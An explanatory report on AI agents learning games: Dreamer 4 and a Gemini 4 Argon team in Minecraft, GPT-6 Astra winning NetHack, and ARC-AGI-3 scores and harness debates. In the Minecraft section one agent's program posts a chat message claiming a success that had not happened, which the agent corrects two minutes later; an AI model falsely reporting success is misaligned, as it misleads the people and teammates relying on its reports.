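Dreamer 4 had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and it could not play the real game until the test. Hafner and colleagues ruled out practice in the game with robots in mind, because a half-trained robot can do damage while it practises. They trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play that OpenAI had commissioned for VPT, in which the players' actions are known. That is about 183 million frames, more than the 100 million steps DreamerV3 needed, but roughly a hundredth of the video VPT learned from.

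Training had three phases. First, the world model learned to predict the recorded video, given the actions. Next, the agent learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would bring a reward. Finally, it practised inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. This last phase used only the sign of each advantage, meaning whether an action did better or worse than expected, and ignored its size. The world model stayed fixed during practice, and the policy was penalised for straying far from what it had learned by imitation.

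| Agent | Training material | Furthest items reached, as a share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| VPT, after extra training on the early game | 270,000 hours of labelled YouTube video | sticks, 53% |
| Gemma 3, trained to imitate the recordings | general text and images, then the recordings | iron pickaxe, 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | the recordings, then practice in the world model | iron pickaxe, 29%; diamond, 0.7% |

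Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of its hour-long episodes but got diamonds in about seven of every 1,000. It was the first agent to get diamonds without practising in the real game. It did not have to work out the order of the tools, because a fixed list of prompts specified which item to pursue next.

Gemma 3 is a pretrained model that handles text and images, and its general knowledge gave it a clear advantage over a network trained from scratch to imitate the same recordings. A policy built on Dreamer 4's world model did better still, even before any imagined practice, so in this comparison learning to predict Minecraft video was more useful than much broader pretraining. This practice then improved success rates further, most of all for the hardest items.

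Practice in a world model is useful only if the model is accurate, because an agent could otherwise learn tricks that work only in the model. To check this, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the best earlier one. When the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model can still draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves.

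The model needed little information about the players' actions. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it gained 85% to 100% of the accuracy that actions for all the hours would have added, depending on the measure. In another test, Hafner and colleagues supplied actions only for the Overworld, where the game starts. The model still made 76% to 80% of the possible gain in accuracy in the game's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End. It had already trained on video from both, so it only had to transfer what it had learned about the controls.

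### A team of language models finishes the game

To finish Minecraft, a player has to defeat the Ender Dragon, and obtaining a diamond is only an early step. The player builds a portal to the Nether, a lava-filled underworld, and collects blaze rods and ender pearls to make Eyes of Ender. These lead to an underground stronghold with a portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, describe how four agents did all this in 27 hours and 14 minutes. A copy of Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model, controlled each player. They played in a newly generated world on Easy difficulty. The agents had one paragraph about the game, which told them to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode and to divide the work as they liked. Their general instructions told them to build reusable tools,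 record lessons and report honestly.

The agents worked through a harness, the software around a language model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs with Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, rather than by seeing the screen and pressing keys. One program might send the player to certain coordinates to mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent then received text with the player's position, health and inventory, or an error message, and wrote the next program. The agents could also send one another chat messages and read shared notes.

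| Time into the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | An agent proposes a division of labour |
| 1 h 42 min | The portal to the Nether opens |
| about 5 h 30 min | The team has 15 ender pearls |
| 10 h 46 min | An agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End opens |
| about 21 h | An agent points out that crystals are healing the dragon |
| 26 h 35 min | The team destroys the last crystal |
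| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

The team had diamonds within two hours. It wrote 2,783 programs in all, 22% of which ended in an error, and its players died 605 times, or once every 2.7 minutes on average. A player who dies in Minecraft comes back but drops everything it was carrying, and those items soon disappear. One player burned to death while carrying twelve blaze powder, and the team took more than six hours to get any blaze powder home.

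Some failures led to lasting improvements. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 later programs, written by all four agents. Another helper, used in 1,519 programs, stopped leftover code from a program that had run out of time. The agents also corrected false reports. One agent's program posted a chat message reporting a success that had not happened, and two minutes later the agent explained, "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch".

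#### Finding the stronghold from two throws

A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so one throw gives the direction but not the distance. An agent named janesick threw two eyes from different places, and its program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds. Each flight defined a line on the map, and the stronghold had to be near the point where the lines crossed.

Minecraft measures positions in blocks of one metre, with x increasing to the east and z to the south. The first throw gave the line

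(x, z) = (17.5, −164.5) + t × (0.3237, −0.9461)

where t is the distance from the throw. The eye was therefore flying mostly north and slightly east. The second throw gave another line of the same form. At the crossing, both lines have the same x and the same z, which makes two equations for the two unknown distances. The program solved them and got x = 432 and z = −1,376, about 1,280 metres from the first throw.

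The portal room was at x = 463 and z = −1,406. The estimate was 31 metres off in one direction and 30 in the other, or about 43 metres in a straight line, which was close enough to find the room.

Human players have long used this method, so the model probably learned it in training. The game had just generated the world, so the agent had to work out the coordinates by applying the method during the run.

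The player carrying all twelve eyes then drowned on the way to the stronghold. Two agents sent a teammate the eyes' exact location and the time they would vanish, and the teammate recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare.

#### A dragon that kept healing

In the End, crystals on top of ten tall pillars restore the dragon's health, so players normally destroy the crystals first. The Gemini team spent nearly eight hours on the dragon before one agent pointed out that the crystals kept returning it to full health.

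Meanwhile, the agents tried other explanations and tactics. They read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote rules based on their failures, such as approaching it only while it was perched. They also thought the dragon sometimes got stuck. About 17.5 hours in, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes of one another so that the game would unload the End and reset the dragon. The dragon killed the players 69 times during the run.

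After the agent auratian identified the crystals as the cause, it found a way to reach them without a pickaxe. A player could stack dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down by hand. The team took 4 hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten crystals and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

Minecraft guides routinely explain what the crystals do, so this fact was very probably in Gemini 4 Argon's training data. If so, the agents spent those hours without using information the model already had. Their discovery may have been closer to recalling a fact at the right moment than to learning a new rule.

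### What the dragon run cost and how far it goes

Faldor and colleagues estimate that running the four players up to the win cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices. The agents made roughly 24,000 calls to the model, which processed 1.35 billion tokens of input, most of it already stored from earlier calls, and produced about 16 million tokens of output. The session cost about $810 in total, or $1,620 at standard prices, including a further day of play and an observer, a fifth copy of the model that watched for cheating.

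The agents had a great deal of help from their interface, Mineflayer, which identified nearby blocks and creatures exactly, even behind solid rock, and planned walking routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, as Dreamer 4 did, remains much harder. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and players can't starve to death. The server restarted six times during the run. The researchers describe only that one run, so nobody can say how often the same team would win.

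Two amateur projects had already reported dragon kills. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty with 37 Minecraft tools made for it. In the other, a planner paired with a model that selected actions won on Peaceful difficulty, in a fixed world known to suit fast play. The Gemini run was new in that the agents wrote all their own game tools, apart from the standard library and its route planner, and played in a random world.

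A long run can also go badly wrong. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (September 2026) describes a 141-hour Minecraft test by the company Vals AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got further in the test than any other system had, but it stored its most valuable items in one chest, and an exploding monster destroyed the chest and the bed where its player would return after death. Astra then spent hours growing potatoes. This behaviour shows only that it stopped making progress towards its goal, not that it was "defeated", as the headline puts it. The Gemini agents also lost items constantly, but they had teammates that could fetch the items or supply new ones.

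### NetHack, where a death ends the game

In NetHack, a player who dies has to start again in a new dungeon. To win, the player must reach the bottom of the dungeon, take the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the top, and then cross several more worlds to offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. The game's many kinds of monsters and objects interact in ways that can kill a careless player at any point.

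Early language models made little progress in NetHack. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* test scores a new game as 0% and ascension as 100%, and OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average, at 1.57%. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only the third level of the dungeon.

GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, after coming close on its first. As far as Kenny could determine in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, through a text terminal on a public server, and the winning game took 37,140 turns.

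In January, Kenny built a harness by hand and expected that a model would need a carefully designed one to win. For the September games, Astra wrote the whole harness, and Kenny did not read any of the code. The harness added some structure to the text on the terminal and let Astra send several actions at once. Helper programs did the tedious work, and Astra kept its memory in files instead of one very long conversation.

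Astra could also consult the game's source code, which contains the exact rules for every monster and object but not the layout of the dungeon it was in. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes reading the source as practically a rite of passage for human enthusiasts. But an agent that can read the rules doesn't have to discover them by experiment, as AdA had to in XLand. Astra's main difficulty was applying the rules for tens of thousands of turns without a fatal mistake. Kenny had often found that a model could explain a danger and then fail to act on it.

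Other programs had won NetHack before Astra. Ryan and colleagues count two bot victories before 2020, both on an earlier version of the game. One was by SWAGGINZZZ, which finished in 7 minutes and 15 seconds in 2019. *SWAGGINZZZ*, its makers' account, explains that a person played the first six minutes to find a fountain. The bot then used a cluster of computers to predict the game's random numbers and won in about another minute. The game's developers soon closed the loophole. Because the bot could predict the random numbers, its win is little evidence of an ability to handle unexpected events.

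In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, a software-testing company, reported a much more reliable method. Their search system finds a winning sequence within five minutes in nearly 80% of NetHack games, each starting from a fixed random seed. AI agents help by writing partial strategies, and the search fills in the rest. As with Go-Explore, a death only delays the search, because the system can try the same game again. Astra had one life in each game and couldn't go back, so its single win and the 80% rate measure different abilities.

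### What changed while the agents learned

DreamerV3 and the Gemini team both obtained diamonds, but they learned differently. DreamerV3 updated its network weights, which had to work in worlds it had never played because every episode took place in a new one. Gemini 4 Argon was already trained when the run began, and its weights stayed fixed while its notes and programs grew.

| System | Knowledge at the start | What changed |
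|---|---|---|
| VPT | none | weights, first from video and then from play |
| DreamerV3 | none | weights, during play |
| Dreamer 4 | none | weights, from recordings and imagined play |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Minecraft and Mineflayer, from pretraining | shared notes and helper code |
| GPT-6 Astra in NetHack | the game, from pretraining, with the source code at hand | files and a self-written harness |

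Notes can spread a lesson much faster than training. One agent's experience and one message were enough to get the crafting fix to all four players, whereas a network usually needs many examples before its behaviour changes reliably. But a note helps only if the agent reads it and acts on it, and the lesson still applies. The helper functions from the Gemini run could be useful in any Minecraft world, but the coordinates would be useless in a new one.

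It is unknown how much the notes helped. Faldor and colleagues did not send a second team into a new world with the first team's notes, or compare teams with and without a shared memory. Astra's third NetHack attempt may have gone better because of code and notes from the first two, or because the dungeon was easier, and three games are too few to tell which.

As in hide-and-seek, playing times aren't directly comparable between pretrained agents and those that start from scratch. The Gemini team had diamonds in under two hours, while DreamerV3 needed up to 1,389 hours of play. A fairer comparison would change the recipes, so that the agents had to find the new chain by experiment instead of relying on the model's knowledge of the normal game. Faldor and colleagues accept that their run doesn't test this. It shows that a general-purpose model can keep turning what it knows into working programs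 for more than a day, but not that it can play a game it has never seen.

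## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can learn a game it has never seen, which the Minecraft run could not test. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, launched this set of small puzzle games in March 2026. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. At launch, none of the leading language models scored above 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another on the same games. The main difference between the tests was how much the surrounding software let the model remember.

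### What the player gets

The board is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player receives the current board and takes one action: pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking a square. The available actions vary by game. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The only sign of success is moving on to the next level.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the rules the foundation's designers followed. The games could rely on basic ideas about the world, for example that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. They could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures (like the key in Montezuma's Revenge) or conventions such as green for "go".

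The games also had to differ from existing video games and from one another. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction that a player can sometimes finish by luck. In the game ls20, random play finishes the first level once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine several mechanisms, and the designers required that random play not beat them within a million steps.

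The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished all its levels without having seen it before. A typical person may not be able to finish every game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

There are three sets of games, and the difference between them matters for every score below:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play and study;
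- 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models;
- 55 fully private games, which it keeps for its competition.

The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanisms.

### Working out a game from its first clicks

In the public game s5i5, the player adjusts coloured parts by clicking on controls. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some of the notes Astra kept while playing, from which one can reconstruct how a player could work out the controls.

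Suppose a player starts by clicking on a few shapes to see what happens. A click at (59, 11) makes the part in colour 14 longer. The player clicks there again to check that the effect repeats. A click at (39, 4) makes the part in colour 9 shorter, which suggests different parts have different controls. A click at (49, 18) rotates something, so clicks can change more than length.

The player can now describe most of what the controls do with a short list of lengths and a rotation, without having to think of the board as 4,096 separate squares. The player can also predict a click's result before making it.

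On the eighth level, Astra planned to extend the colour-8 part to length 3, retract the colour-10 part to length 2, and then shorten the colour-8 part to length 1. Extending a part that has to end up short would be pointless if only the final lengths mattered, so the order of the moves evidently matters too.

Besides understanding the controls, the player has to guess which arrangement completes the level. A player who understands the controls perfectly can still pursue the wrong goal.

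### How the score works

The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, the foundation takes the people who finished it, ranks them by the number of actions they used and picks roughly the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the agent finishes in a actions, the agent's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that uses fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, which the foundation caps so that one lucky shortcut cannot have too much effect on the result.

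Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, the score is

E = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and unfinished levels count as zero. The bonus for speed can't raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels the agent finished. The final score is the average over all games.

Take an agent that finishes four levels of a six-level game:

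| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 3 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.75 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores 27%. If it had also finished the last two levels at the human baseline, it would have scored 80%. An agent that finishes all six levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, so a low score can result from using too many actions as well as from not finishing levels.

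The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, or test a plan in a program of its own, without lowering its score. When testing commercial models, the foundation stops a run after five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a finished level is (1/5)², or 4%.

### StochasticGoose and the 2025 preview

Before the launch, the foundation held a month-long competition with three public and three private games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned by trial and error. Dries Smit developed it at Tufa Labs, an AI research company.

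Most of the possible actions in these games are clicks on one of 4,096 squares, and many of those clicks do nothing. If 40 squares on a board respond, random clicking hits one of them about once in 102 tries. According to Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, the program uses a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images, to predict which actions will change the board. It then favours those actions.

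The network can learn from every action without waiting for the agent to finish a level, because each action either changes the board or doesn't. Novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge got around sparse rewards in a similar way. But a change on the board isn't necessarily progress. In a game where the player walks around, almost every step changes the board, so the predictions give little guidance about where to go.

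StochasticGoose finished 18 levels of the private games and scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, finished 13 levels and scored 6.71%. It mapped the boards it had encountered and the actions that led from one to another; this map resembles the archive in Go-Explore. ARC Prize says both programs searched through as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

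In an interview with MLST, a podcast that Tufa Labs sponsors, Smit described his program as a brute-force search limited to actions that changed the board. Its results collapsed when the foundation began scoring action efficiency and added unseen games.

### Under 1% at launch

Language models did even worse at first. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In its prompt, the foundation told them only that they were playing a game and that the goal was to win. They received the board as text and had no tools. The harness carried over their visible replies from turn to turn.

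On the same day, the AI company Symbolica reported in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it had scored 36.08% on the 25 public games. It used Opus 4.6 with a harness Symbolica built, in which one copy of the model directs the work without playing, while others play and send back short summaries. Without the harness, Opus 4.6 had scored about 0.2% on the same games.

The foundation did not count such results as progress towards general intelligence. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. So the model could read the board and play well with the right procedure, but a procedure that worked in one game might be useless in the next. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation also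 released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

By August, several harnesses had reached 99% or 100% on those games without such replays. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The program is a world model, like Dreamer's, but in readable code. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran games that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the average.

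A harness called Retrodict, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, scored 99.9% at a cost of $654. In this harness, the model can't act on a theory about the rules until it reproduces the game's recorded history. NVIDIA (2026) used Claude Opus 5 in a general coding-agent system to finish all 183 public levels with a score of 100%.

### Why forgetting mattered

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

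First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes with them, but it had to interpret the game again on each turn. Second, once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. One board takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 boards.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. Both scores are for the public games, so they are not comparable to the official 7.8%.

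The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus score was about four times the previous record. That record would then be close to the 7.8% on the semi-private games, which suggests Opus 5 was tested on those games. If so, the comparison mixes an easier set of games with a harder one. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

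### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with two setups. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The provider adapter also retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had recommended.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
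|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. On the standard harness, more reasoning usually helped, but Astra did better with none than with a little. This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, the model did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

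The adapter run at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it has worked out the mechanism. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

Astra needed fewer actions than people, but it cost far more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

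### The notes Astra kept

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it went along. On the eighth level of s5i5, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which recorded the level, a rotation and the length of a part. Astra wrote the three-move plan described earlier on one line, as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another note listed the controls by position, with entries such as "rotate=(49,18)".

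In wa30, a game in which a character moves around and carries things, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The note records the turn, the character's position, that it was carrying nothing and the direction it was facing. ARC Prize had found similar notes from other models, but considered Astra's more precise and compact.

Such a note leaves out nearly everything on the board and keeps what the model needs to predict its next moves. The notes also preserve Astra's plans on the standard harness, where its private reasoning disappears after each action. Without a written plan, Astra has to work it out again from the board.

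Astra's notes are weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments, in which researchers edited an agent's stored plan and the agent often took a different route. The foundation published the notes and replays but did not report testing whether changing a rule in the notes would change how Astra played.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, lets the model run code, and there its notes developed into programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added one for the rules of combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. The game's levels keep adding mechanisms, and the order of the programs suggests that the model kept what it had and wrote a new program for each addition.

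### The November models and the December competition

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra raised the scores in November to 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 did better on the standard harness, scoring 79% according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) and 81.2% in December according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model that finished Minecraft, scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

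The foundation announced the results of its yearly competition on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access, which ruled out calling a commercial model such as Astra.

Tufa Labs had moved on from StochasticGoose. ARC Prize describes the entry with which the team won an interim prize at the end of June, called the Duck. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, a small pretrained model with open weights, and plays in this cycle:

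1. The harness puts the current board into Python variables.
2. The model looks at the board as an image or as text, or zooms in on one region.
3. It writes and runs a few lines of Python to analyse the board or take an action.
4. It reads the result and writes the next lines.

When the conversation gets too long, the Duck drops the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent history. OpenAI blamed the same kind of truncation for Sol's troubles. It may do less harm here, because the model can store its findings in its Python session. The team reported that hand-made tools made the model play worse and that the gains came from better base models and using images. The final entry may have changed after June.

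*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This agent also uses a pretrained Qwen model. It tests a theory about the rules with a short batch of actions, then records the result in a file. The files contain confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games, so everything the agent learns about a game is in its files and context.

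StochasticGoose had learned by training a network on the results of its actions. The language models in these later entries can already write programs and test ideas, and they play mainly to find out the game's rules.

These are the main scores under the launch version's scoring method:

| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | semi-private | 0.5% |
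| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Symbolica's | public | 36.1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | retained reasoning and compaction | public | 38.3% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's | public | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |
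| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | provider adapter | semi-private | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | semi-private | 81.2% |
| December | Tufa Labs' entry | its own | fully private | 72.6% |

Tufa Labs' score doesn't mean that its small model learns better than GPT-6 Astra did on the standard harness, because the team could design its system for this kind of game, and the system played a different set of games.

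### Which score measures the model?

The foundation considers comparisons on the standard harness fair because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, sees the gap between Astra's scores as evidence that the software mattered more than the reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

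OpenAI argues that a benchmark never measures a model in isolation. Its models are trained with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way, so in OpenAI's view a harness that discards this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage they don't have in practice. NVIDIA attributes performance on long tasks to the whole agent system, including its memory and tools.

In his reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score for each model.

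Under Chollet's distinction, the adapter score is the better measure of what Astra can learn, because retained reasoning and compaction give the model no information about the games. The human testers could also remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so the adapter is closer to the conditions under which they set the baseline. The standard score more narrowly measures how well a model plays when it can remember only what it puts in its notes.

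The adapter alone can't explain Astra's results either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3% on easier games. On the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, so much of the improvement came from the model. But Constantin points out that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, exaggerates the model's contribution because the two scores come from different harnesses.

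Neither harness can measure how much a model practised on similar games before the test. The foundation suspects that this kind of practice inflated scores on its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles instead of games. In one test, Gemini 3 used those puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make direct memorisation unlikely, but a company could still train a model on many generated games in the same format, which the foundation can't prevent by standardising the harness.

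## What the cases show about general intelligence

Practice before a test affects comparisons in all eight cases, not just ARC-AGI-3. The table lists one or two agents from each case and converts their steps to playing time at ten steps a second. At that rate, 20 billion steps take about 63 years.

| Case and agent | Prior knowledge | Experience | Observes and controls | Held out | Result there |
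|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, RND | none | 0.5 billion steps, 1.6 years | screen; joystick | nothing | no test |
| Hide-and-seek, all six stages | none | 110 billion steps, 350 years | positions of visible objects; moving, grabbing, locking | five tasks with the same kinds of objects | modest help on three, after further training |
| XLand, AdA | none | 100 billion steps, 317 years | own view and a goal code; moving and handling objects | combinations of goal and rules | improved within a few trials, as people did |
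| Coins and mazes, CoinRun agent | none | 200 million steps, 8 months | screen; running and jumping | levels with the coin moved | usually ignored the coin |
| Sokoban, DRC | none | 1 billion steps, 3 years | whole board; four moves | new levels of the same size | solved 99% |
| Craftax, PPO agent | none | 20 billion steps, 63 years | its surroundings; moving, fighting, crafting | a new world in each episode | 71% of the maximum return |
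| Minecraft, DreamerV3 | none | 100 million steps, 4 months | screen; simplified controls | a new world in each episode | every trained agent found a diamond |
| Minecraft, Gemini 4 Argon team | pretraining that covered the game | 27 hours of play | text reports; short programs | one new world | killed the dragon |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with adapter | pretraining | fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | grid of coloured squares; keys and clicks | 55 semi-private games | 98.6% |

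The rate of ten steps a second is arbitrary. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, and at that speed DreamerV3's experience amounts to 58 days. For the two pretrained models, the table counts only their steps during the test, because their earlier training on text and images can't be converted into steps.

The environments also differ in what they change from one task to the next. Craftax and Minecraft change the map but keep the rules. XLand recombines familiar rules, and ARC-AGI-3 deliberately uses different mechanisms in its private games. A score of 99% on new Sokoban levels and one of 98.6% on new ARC-AGI-3 games therefore measure very different kinds of generality.

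### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight in the sum.

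There are infinitely many such worlds, so they can't all have equal weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give simple worlds more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Suppose there were only three worlds, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist with a perfect score in the third and zero in the others would get 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that scored 0.5 in the first two and zero in the third would get about 0.078. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

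Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The choice of programming language for the descriptions can also change how two agents compare. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is hard to build a practical test from the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

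Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. His definition rewards a learner for acquiring skill efficiently. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the final score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how valuable each one is. The terms other than skill all measure information about the task's shortest solution:

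- Prior knowledge is the share of that solution already contained in the learner at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives during training. Repetition of something it has already absorbed doesn't count.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing from the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that is perfect in training.

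The corridor with the lever shows the effect of the last term. The simplest program that is perfect in training repeats seven moves. If the test uses the same corridor, that program already solves it, so the difficulty is zero and a perfect score earns no credit. If the lever and exit swap places, the seven moves fail and the learner can earn credit for solving the new layout.

Suppose two learners master a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.6. The faster learner scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2, and the slower one scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75.

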